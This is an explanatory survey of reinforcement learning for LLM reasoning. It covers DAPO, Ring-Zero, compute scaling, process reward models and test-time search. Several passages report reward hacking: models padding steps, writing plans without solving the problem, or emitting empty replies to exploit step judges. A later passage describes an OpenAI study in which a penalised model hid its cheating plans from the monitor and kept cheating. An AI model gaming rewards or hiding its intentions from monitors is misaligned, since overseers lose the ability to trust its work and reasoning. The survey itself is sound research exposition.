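Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's score of 47% on the AIME with Qwen2.5-32B, but reached only 30% with plain GRPO. *DAPO* (2025) describes the changes that raised their score to 50%. The researchers also released the code and data.

One problem was entropy collapse. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are, and when it falls too far, the responses in a group become nearly identical. GRPO's clipping contributes to this by limiting how much unlikely tokens can gain. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. DAPO's clip-higher method raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit the same.

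A group of answers that are all right or all wrong provides no training signal. As the model improves, more groups contain only right answers, so fewer questions contribute to each update. DAPO uses dynamic sampling to discard all-right and all-wrong groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones.

DAPO makes two other changes related to length. It gives every token in the batch equal weight, and it treats responses that hit the length limit more gently. An abrupt penalty can lower the reward for sound reasoning just because it is long, so DAPO first tried ignoring unfinished responses, then added a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480.

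The team added the changes one at a time:

| Training method | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore unfinished responses | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight per token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling gave the largest gain, but the changes might rank differently if they were added in another order. DAPO needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run. The step count overstates the savings in compute, because dynamic sampling generates extra responses and throws them away.

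The rise from near 0% to 50% overstates what the model learned. The chat version of the same Qwen model scores roughly 17–27% on this exam. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the wording around a question. The 7B version averaged 38.2% on five tests when it saw only the question, and 0% when the question came with the instructions from DeepSeek's R1-Zero prompt. Some of the improvement in such experiments therefore comes from recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed.

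### Why responses grow longer

*DAPO* reports that averaging the loss within each response, as GRPO does, caused unhealthy increases in length and entropy because long stretches of gibberish or repetition were barely penalized. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Ring-Zero* for a 104-billion-parameter model. Giving every token equal weight made responses much longer, while averaging within each response kept their length flat.

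Averaging over the tokens within a response can make responses longer or shorter, because it weakens both the penalty on long wrong answers and the push toward long right ones. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many of the long responses are right. Liu and colleagues' derivation supports giving every token equal weight, which follows the gradient of the average reward but doesn't guarantee that responses will stay short.

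Tang and colleagues found that the model's responses kept growing even on easy questions that it already answered correctly on the first try. Doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely improved the reward. They call this "length inertia".

Longer responses during training are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. Some of the added length is useful, as the jump in R1-Zero's accuracy suggests, but some comes from the loss formula or from the model using more of the tokens it is allowed.

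### How the gains scale with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how training recipes improve with compute. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, tested it on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate:

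R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the training compute, R₀ is the starting success rate, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, twice C_mid achieves 80% of the gain and four times C_mid achieves 94%, so further compute with the same model, data and recipe can add little.

The ScaleRL recipe combines existing techniques and reached a ceiling of 0.61, higher than those of the recipes behind DAPO and several other models. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the result at 100,000.

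The software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio ρ. Using higher precision in the model's final layer to reduce this mismatch had one of the largest effects, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Whether advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, the whole batch's, or not at all made little difference, so GRPO's difficulty bias may not matter much in practice.

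How much each choice matters depends on the others, though. When Khatri and colleagues started from the complete ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they reached it. Even the precision fix mattered little for the 8B model in that test.

Allowing longer responses and using larger models raised peak performance more reliably. Increasing the response limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but improved the final result. A larger model with 16 expert subnetworks outperformed the 8B model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

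An S-curve looks nearly straight in the middle when compute is on a logarithmic axis. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a straight line and an S-curve both fitted its training runs very well, and that predictions were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but less reliable in coding and planning. The two formulas give similar predictions over that range but very different ones for 100 times as much compute. OpenAI's straight-looking training curve for o1 is therefore compatible with either continued gains or a ceiling just beyond the plot.

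### Ring-Zero at a trillion parameters

In July 2026 Tang and colleagues, from Ant Group and three Chinese universities, reported a training run like R1-Zero's on a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. They also trained a model with 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active.

The first stage used 16 responses per question and raised the length limit in steps from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. The team then collected the model's shortest correct responses, had the model remove redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. A second stage of reinforcement learning followed. Scores are in percent, and HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT:

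| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104B, first reinforcement learning | 71.2 | 65.3 | 50.3 |
| 1T, first reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 84.2 | 66.2 |
| 1T, fine-tuned on its own short solutions | 92.3 | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| 1T, second reinforcement learning | 93.5 | 92.5 | 78.1 |

The larger model learned faster and reached a higher score. It took 3,600 steps to get its first-stage result, while the smaller model was still far behind after 5,200. But the larger model didn't catch up with the leading models of the time, several of which scored 95–98% on the 2026 AIME.

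A third stage trained the model to work within different length limits. On the 2026 AIME, the model scored 68.8% with about 2,400 tokens per response and 90.8% with about 8,100. Increasing the length to about 20,800 tokens raised the score only to 91.4%.

Tang and colleagues also tracked pass@1024, which rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call the early phase "discovery", when the model begins to solve problems it had not solved in 1,024 tries, and the later phase "sharpening", when it more reliably solves problems it can already solve. The result is relevant to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only selects existing ones. However, it comes from one model, and pass@1024 can also level off because a test has few unsolved problems left.

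The paper credits the project's success to scale rather than hand-designed methods. The larger model did number its steps and check its work without the reward that the smaller one had needed for this. But the pipeline still involved a good deal of design. In tests on the smaller model, training crashed without the penalty for drifting from the reference model, a penalty that DAPO and Dr. GRPO leave out. It also crashed without a correction for the mismatch between the software used to generate responses and the software used for training. And when the format reward didn't require the response to end after the answer, the model added endless garbled text.

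### Where outcome rewards stop working

Very hard questions give almost no training signal. If the model solves a question once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 attempts contains a right answer only 1.6% of the time. DAPO's dynamic sampling doesn't solve this, because it discards groups in which every answer is wrong. Tang and colleagues started with easier questions and moved to harder ones as the model improved. This helps only if there are questions of intermediate difficulty.

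A stronger base model also helps. When Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, it barely improved. With additional pretraining on mathematics, the model improved much more from the same kind of training.

All-wrong groups can even reinforce wrong answers if the reward includes anything besides accuracy. Suppose all eight responses are wrong, but one gets a bonus of 0.01 for being short. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives that response an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only right answer in a group of eight would get. *EFRame* (2025) warns that such side rewards can lead to reward hacking, and therefore uses right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

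Loss of diversity can also stop learning, because a group of nearly identical responses usually gets identical rewards. Methods that speed up learning may make the loss of diversity worse. Tang and colleagues compared GRPO with DAPO and with CISPO, a method that limits the weight of each token but never cuts off its gradient. CISPO learned fastest but was the most prone to entropy collapse, while GRPO learned slowest and was the least prone to it.

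The most basic requirement is a reliable checker. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness was hard to determine, and did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long. Checkers can misread even numerical answers when they are written as formulas, so the DAPO team had a language model rewrite questions to make every answer a whole number. If the original answer was (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asked for a + b + c.

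Ring-Zero's later stages used a language model to decide whether an answer matched the key, because answers to harder problems can often be written in several ways. Writing and other open-ended tasks usually have no key. For these tasks, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps, because a trained reward model becomes easier to exploit as training continues.

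Finally, even a perfect answer checker doesn't show which steps helped or hurt, a problem called credit assignment. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a chain of thought spends 2,000 tokens on a mistaken approach and then finds the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the recovery. If a nearly perfect solution ends with an arithmetic slip, training discourages all the good steps before it. The model can still learn which steps help, because useful steps should appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, but this takes many samples.

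## Step-level rewards inside reinforcement learning

A reward for the final answer carries at most one bit of information, however long the response is. If one version of a step leads to the right answer 40% of the time and another 30% of the time, training needs about 180 responses with each version before the gap reaches two standard errors. An accurate judge of steps could tell the two versions apart from one response each.

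Step rewards could also rank attempts when all of them fail, which is common. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that on 46% of MATH problems, every answer sampled from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model was wrong. After one pass of GRPO training, the figure was still 40%.

Early results were disappointing. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, PRM scores were no better as a reward than ORM scores. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that, by late 2024, automatically trained PRMs had improved on outcome rewards by 1–2% at best in published work.

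### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues argued that earlier work had rewarded the wrong quantity. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels estimate a step's value, meaning the chance Q of reaching the right answer after it. That number mixes what the step contributed with how promising the solution already was. They proposed rewarding the change instead:

A(step h) = Q(after step h) − Q(after step h − 1).

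In reinforcement learning, the change a step makes to the model's chance of success is the step's advantage, which Setlur and colleagues also call progress. Suppose a model starts a problem with a 40% chance of success. It restates the question (still 40%), sets up the right equation (70%), and then makes a slip (20%). If the reward is the value, meaning the chance of success after the step, restating the question earns 0.4, and doing so ten times earns 4. Even the slip earns 0.2. If the reward is the change, the three steps earn 0, +0.3 and −0.5. The changes always add up to the final chance minus the starting chance, so padding can't raise the total.

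*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that maximizing the total advantage, measured under any fixed policy, leads to the same best policy as maximizing the true reward. Using values as the reward instead can lead to a worse policy.

The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call that model the prover and argue on theoretical grounds that it should differ from the policy. If the two are the same, the step rewards add nothing, because the ordinary policy gradient already follows the policy's own advantages on average. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any position and a very weak one from almost none, so in both cases a single step barely changes the chance of success.

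One way to get a suitable prover is to let the policy make K attempts and keep the best, which raises its success rate from Q to 1 − (1 − Q)^K. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time after a good step and 2% after a bad one, four attempts raise those rates to 34% and 8%, which makes the difference much clearer. But if the rates are 50% and 30%, 32 attempts raise both above 99.99%, and almost no difference remains.

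A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict the prover's advantages. During reinforcement learning, the update weights each step by

Q(policy) + α · A(prover),

where α sets the strength of the progress reward. A step that helps the prover therefore gets some credit even when the solution ends in a wrong answer.

Setlur and colleagues tested this on MATH with Google's Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training matched the outcome-only accuracy in about a sixth as many iterations. The 2B model was the best prover for both sizes, although both policies soon overtook it. The PAV-trained 2B model was also more than 7% ahead in pass@N for every N up to 128. Once N reached 64, the model trained on outcomes alone did worse than the supervised fine-tuned model it started from, probably because its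 samples had become too similar.

The sixfold saving covers only reinforcement learning and excludes the many completions sampled to train the PAV. The policies were ordinary chat-era models that wrote short solutions with one step per line, so the result may not hold for chains of thought with thousands of tokens.

### Why DeepSeek did without PRMs

DeepSeek had tried PRMs and counted them among its unsuccessful attempts in the original January 2025 report on R1. It gave three reasons:

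- General reasoning has no natural unit that could serve as a step. Most experiments split the text at line breaks, but a long chain of thought may spread one calculation over ten lines, or raise an idea and drop it pages later.
- Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is difficult. Labels from models may be unreliable, and people can't label enough steps.
- The policy learns to exploit a learned judge. Retraining the judge to keep up takes more compute and, as *DeepSeek-R1* puts it, "introduces additional complexity into the training pipeline".

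DeepSeek accepted that PRMs rank finished responses well, but judged their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. It published no scores from the attempt, so outsiders can't tell which PRM it used or how badly training went. Later papers do give examples that support DeepSeek's third reason against PRMs.

### How models exploit step rewards

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it as a reward for three Qwen models. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step onward. Their proposal, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum, as when a PRM ranks finished solutions by their worst step. Steps after the worst one get zero. Here is how the two rules treat an invented four-step solution that goes wrong in the third step:

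| Step | PRM reward | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Set up the equation | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Calculate wrongly | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| State the conclusion | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives planning the most credit, even though the solution fails. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained this way learned to write plans and never solve the problem. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

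With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. Step rewards alone brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for answer checking alone, and reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps that answer checking needed. But at training step 270, the PRM's scores rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The PRM scores each reasoning step from the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a high score whether or not a solution follows.

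The definition of a step matters because models can also exploit it. Cheng and colleagues compared each step with the average step reward in the other responses, which put solutions with more steps at a disadvantage. The model learned to put its entire response into one step, so the PRM could no longer grade the reasoning step by step.

Cheng and colleagues' best remedy for the late collapse was to add answer checking for about 800 of the 8,000 problems. This prevented the collapse and raised the average score to 53.3%. Nearly all of the combined method's lead over either reward alone comes from one small test, AMC 2023, on which it scored 82.5% and each single reward scored 60%. On the other four tests, the three methods average between 45% and 46%. On the two other base models, the combination had a broader lead of about three to four points over answer checking.

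Answer checking doesn't prevent every failure either. In a run with doubled step rewards, long and repetitive responses that happened to end in the right answer began to earn full outcome rewards at training step 361. Training collapsed within five steps.

### Keeping the answer checker in charge

VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues' method, uses the PRM only when the answer checker provides no training signal. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate trains with ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, it gives each step the sum of its own and all later PRM scores, then compares those sums across the group. A bias that raises or scales all the sums equally cancels out. Adding well-scored steps to a response can still raise the sums for its early steps, so limiting when the PRM is used reduces this exploit but doesn't remove it.

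For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with the product of PRM scores as the only reward. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% for GRPO with answer checking. The 7B model's accuracy was nearly the same with the PRM reward (92.0%) as with GRPO and answer checking (92.3%). VeriGate's headline gains of 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the average over six tests rose by 3.0 for the 1.5B model and 1.6 for the 7B model.

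Most of VeriGate's benefit seems to come from the gate. Adding it to the crude product reward raised the 1.5B model's average from 10.0% to 26.7%, and the full method reached 27.8%. Without the gate, VeriGate's more careful credit assignment scored 21.7%, below plain GRPO.

Agrawal and colleagues also scored responses to the hardest problems with a second PRM, from Math-Shepherd. The model trained on the product reward averaged 0.51 on the PRM used in its training and 0.03 on Math-Shepherd's. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. This is good evidence that the first model had learned the quirks of its training PRM. But both models got fewer than 2% of these problems right, so even the reasoning that scored better on the second PRM rarely led to correct answers.

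In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the PRM to select which responses to train on, and base the reward only on the answer. Their method, PROF, samples more responses than it needs. It keeps the correct responses with the highest average step scores, along with either the lowest-scoring incorrect responses or a random selection of them, and balances the two groups.

The alternative in the comparison, adding the average step score to the outcome reward, led to padding. The model wrote longer and longer responses full of repetitive steps, and its samples became nearly identical. Padding can raise an average as well as a sum. If a four-step solution scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, its average is about 0.73. Adding six trivial steps that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.86 without fixing the mistake.

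The table gives average accuracy in percent for all three remedies. Each paper used its own tests and training data, so only numbers in the same row are comparable:

| Remedy and model | Answer checking only | Simple use of a PRM | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURE with some answer checking, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | about 30 | 53.3 |
| VeriGate, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.8 | 10.0 | 27.8 |
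| VeriGate, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0 | 40.9 | 43.6 |
| PROF, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 |
| PROF, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 51.7 |
| PROF, Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 |

In every row, the simple use of a PRM did worse than using no PRM, and the remedy did better than answer checking alone by 1.6 to 5 points. These gains are modest compared with the gain from answer checking itself, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 23.4% to 49.9% in the PROF experiments.

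PROF's effect on reasoning is also modest. As a judge, Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the correct responses that Ye and colleagues sampled from the 7B model before training. Discarding the half with the lowest PRM scores removed 66% of the flawed responses, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of PROF's correct test responses and 8% of GRPO's. If the two audits are comparable, most of the improvement came from outcome rewards.

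### Step rewards from outcome labels

PRIME keeps step rewards but trains the judge alongside the policy, using only outcome labels. The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). An ordinary ORM outputs a score directly. Here the score of a response y is a log-ratio between two language models, one in training and one fixed:

r(y) = β · log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ].

Training adjusts π so that this score predicts whether the answer is right. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Adding up the terms in a step gives a step reward without any step labels. If a step is twice as likely under π as under π_ref, its reward is β · log 2, or about 0.69β. Training such a model on Math-Shepherd's step labels as well didn't improve it.

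According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME gets these token rewards from a model that keeps learning during reinforcement learning, and combines them with the ordinary outcome reward to compute the advantage. The reward model is therefore trained on the policy's latest outputs, including any that exploit the reward, which addresses DeepSeek's complaint about retraining. However, every problem needs an answer key, and the token scores are not guaranteed to match the correctness of the steps. On their five tests, Cheng and colleagues measured 48.9% for a PRIME-trained 7B model and 48.3% for their own model trained with answer checking alone. The two models also differed in training data and other details, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the implicit rewards.

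### A comparison without a learned judge

In July 2026, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, avoided the problem of an exploitable PRM by comparing each step with GSM8K's written solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO and defined the process reward as the share of its steps that matched an expected calculation, with a penalty for writing over 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. Accuracy on the test set depended heavily on the mix:

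| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 |

A ten-point advantage for process rewards is large, but the reward uses extra information from a full worked solution to every problem. The reward is also a single number for the whole response, the share of steps that match the solution, so the gain comes from partial credit and not from locating the decisive step.

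Reasoning did not clearly improve along with accuracy. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the traces from process-only training were logically valid, compared with 40% for outcome-only training and 60% for the 0.9 mix. The abstract claims the opposite for process-only training. The process-only model's solutions were also the furthest from the reference length, by about 6.5 steps on average. Rewarding every matching step creates an incentive to write more of them, even with an exact checker and a length penalty.

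### Is learning from outcomes harder in principle?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, gives the main theoretical argument that step labels are less necessary than they seem. It imagines a fixed collection of solutions, each labeled only with its total reward. A learner looks for step rewards that add up to the right totals, by minimizing

Σ ( r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R )²

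over all the solutions. Here s is the situation before a step, a is the step, H is the number of steps and R is the known total. The learner then uses the fitted r as if people had labeled every step. The theorem bounds the resulting error in estimating how good a policy π is:

error ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n ).

In this bound, n is the number of solutions, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio of how often π takes a step in some situation to how often the data contain that step in that situation. For a fixed error, the bound on n grows with the cube of H, so going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies it by eight.

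The result assumes that the true reward is a sum of step rewards and is among the candidates, and that the data cover every step the new policy might take. Surprisingly, the data need not cover whole solutions, which would be a far more demanding requirement. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 good steps, it is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to write that whole solution.

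Language models lose much of the benefit of counting single steps, because it depends on different paths leading to the same situation, as they do on a chessboard. For a language model, the situation is the entire text so far, and only one path leads to it. In its discussion of training on preferences, the paper acknowledges that the two kinds of coverage then become essentially the same.

In a follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study learners that gather their own data, as in RLVR. They prove that outcome rewards suffice for efficient learning under a similar coverage condition, with the number of samples again growing as H³. But they also construct a two-step problem where, with d features describing the reward, learning takes on the order of d² samples with step rewards and at least exponentially many in d with outcome rewards alone.

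Together, the theorems show that outcome rewards are neither always nearly as good as step rewards nor always much worse. They also assume that both kinds of reward are accurate. In practice, step rewards come from an imperfect PRM that the policy can exploit, while outcome rewards often come from a nearly perfect checker. This difference may well matter more than the number of samples.

### Right answers without supporting reasoning

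Outcome rewards have their own weakness, which is that nothing ties the reasoning to the answer. In April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the connection in two ways. For causal importance, they cut the chain of thought off at each token, made the model answer at once, and compared its probability of giving the original answer with the probability after the full chain:

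CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), for k = 1 to T.

JS is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. A score near zero means the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason. The sufficiency test removed the answer from the chain and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The chain counts as sufficient if both attempts produce the same answer.

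Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks with outcome rewards. The causal importance of the model's chain of thought fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On a matrix-manipulation task, for example, the chains shrank to vague plans even where accuracy rose. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended very low, a model trained to answer without a chain of thought improved about as much.

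The failure is therefore most likely on tasks that a model can learn to do without reasoning, which does not describe most competition mathematics. It can be corrected by fine-tuning on a few good traces before reinforcement learning, which raised both measures. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, kept the accuracy of ordinary RLVR, and needed no expert traces. This reward judges the reasoning as a whole rather than step by step.

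### Grading whole arguments

A proof often has no final answer to match, so unless it is written in a formal language that a program can check, a person or a model has to judge the argument. DeepSeek trained a verifier model to do this for DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing system released in November 2025. The verifier reads a complete proof, lists its problems, and gives a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Experts had scored the first training examples in the same way.

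A verifier could give a proof the right score while listing problems that didn't exist, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the problems were real. It then used the verifier's scores to train the proof writer, which it also rewarded for assessing its own proofs accurately. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each one and used the combined verdicts as labels to train the verifier further. DeepSeek had considered this kind of continual retraining too resource-intensive for R1.

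DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard competition for North American undergraduates, and reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Putnam score doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the model also used a great deal of test-time compute. The reward is still one number for the whole proof, so credit assignment is as coarse as with answer matching, but a faulty step can now lower the reward.

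The leading American laboratories have disclosed much less. When Google DeepMind announced its own gold-medal result in July 2025, it mentioned new reinforcement learning techniques and theorem-proving data but didn't describe the reward. OpenAI has not said whether o1 or o3 received step rewards. Its December 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, its method for teaching these models its safety policies, describes a judge model that scored responses during reinforcement learning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from that judge to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

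OpenAI researchers tested that worry in March 2025 by penalizing a model whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model stopped mentioning these plans but kept cheating. A lab that wants to monitor its models' reasoning therefore has a reason to leave the steps ungraded, even if it could build a better PRM.

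## Sampling many solutions and searching among them

After training, a reward model can also help choose among a model's solutions or steer the model as it writes them. Like majority voting, this uses test-time compute outside the chain of thought and doesn't change the model's parameters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods such as voting and best-of-N, which compare only finished solutions, from methods such as beam search and tree search, which compare unfinished ones.

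### What voting converges to

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of samples and its most common wrong answer in 25%, with the rest scattered over many other answers. After N samples, the right answer leads by 0.15N votes on average, while the random variation in that lead grows only as √N. Voting therefore converges on the right answer. If the common wrong answer appears in 45% of samples instead, voting converges on the wrong one:

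| Samples | At least one is right | Vote is right (wrong answer at 25%) | Vote is right (wrong answer at 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 16 | 99.97% | 78% | 41% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 94% | 33% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 19% |
| 1,024 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 4% |

(The voting figures for more than one sample are approximations.)

As the number of samples grows, voting's accuracy on a test levels off near the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct, and further samples make little difference.

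A weighted vote, which uses a reward model's scores, can overturn the majority. Suppose 40% of samples reach the right answer and 45% reach the same wrong one. If the right solutions score 0.6 on average and the wrong ones 0.5, the right answer wins by 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24 to 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 per sample, so the scorer only has to be slightly informative. Plain best-of-N needs a more reliable scorer, because a single overrated solution can lead it to pick a wrong answer. o1's AIME score was ten points higher with a learned scorer and 1,000 samples than with a vote of 64, which suggests that its right answers were sometimes in the minority.

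### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far the supply of right answers outruns the ability to pick them out. They sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. This is pass@k averaged over a test. The table gives coverage in percent:

| Test and model | One sample | Many samples |
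|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-160M | 0.27 | 57 (10,000 samples) |
| CodeContests, Gemma-2B | 0.02 | 7.1 (10,000 samples) |
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9 | 56 (250 samples) |

CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite is a set of real bugs in open-source software for a model to fix. At the time, the best system using one attempt per bug fixed 43% of them.

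Coverage of a whole test rises much more slowly than pass@k on a single problem, because the easy problems are soon solved and further samples help only with harder ones. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often roughly follows

c ≈ exp(a · k^b),

where k is the number of samples, and a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. For SWE-bench Lite, a curve through the two scores in the table has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% coverage with five attempts, and the measured figure was 29.6%.

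High coverage doesn't always reflect ability. Lucky guesses probably account for much of the tiny Pythia-160M's 57% coverage on MATH, since many of the answers are small whole numbers. But on CodeContests, no Pythia model solved any problem in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues also read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct answers from a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them.

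Selection accuracy improved much less than coverage as the number of samples grew. On 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the answer by majority vote, by best-of-N with a reward model, and by a weighted vote. The method that gained most from the extra samples went from 40.5% to 41.4%, or about one more problem. The reward model was general-purpose, so a PRM trained for mathematics might have done better, but PRMs have also had trouble beating a majority vote.

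When a program can check the solutions, as with formal proofs, higher coverage means more solved problems. Repeated sampling can also save money. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while single attempts with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%. But these results count an attempt as a success if it passes the benchmark's grading tests, and a programmer with a newly reported bug usually has no such tests yet. Both the 56% and the savings are therefore upper limits on what repeated sampling would achieve in practice.

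### Why imperfect checkers cap the gain

Suppose a fraction p of a model's solutions are correct, and a checker accepts all of these along with a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p) · f).

If 40% of samples are correct (p = 0.4) and the checker accepts 1% of wrong ones (f = 0.01), 98.5% of accepted solutions are correct. With the same checker and p = 0.001, only 9% are. Drawing more samples produces more accepted solutions but doesn't change the share that are correct. A checker that seems excellent on easy problems can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, which are the problems that need many samples.

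Taking the solution with the highest learned score can be even worse, because sampling more solutions can lower accuracy. This happened with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, and Hariri and colleagues list it among the main ways that best-of-N fails.

Even software tests can misjudge solutions. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems have tests that can give different results for the same code. Of 122 CodeContests problems they examined, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct, often because the problem allowed several correct outputs and the tests accepted only one.

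### Beam search over steps

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a PRM is more useful when applied before solutions are finished. They used MATH problems, Google's PaLM 2-S* model, and a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. They had first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N exploited its errors, probably because that PRM had learned from GPT-4's solutions.

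With a budget of 16 solutions and a beam width of 4, their beam search works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 candidates for the first step.
2. The PRM scores them, and the program keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four different next steps for each, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
4. The program repeats the scoring and branching until the solutions are finished, for at most 40 rounds, and then takes a weighted vote.

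Lookahead search evaluates a step by generating up to k further steps and scoring the result. This should make the evaluation more accurate, but it multiplies the compute required by k + 1.

At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. As the budget grew toward 256 solutions, the advantage shrank, and beam search often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst at the same budget. Snell and colleagues attribute this to search exploiting the PRM. Some solutions that search favored ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

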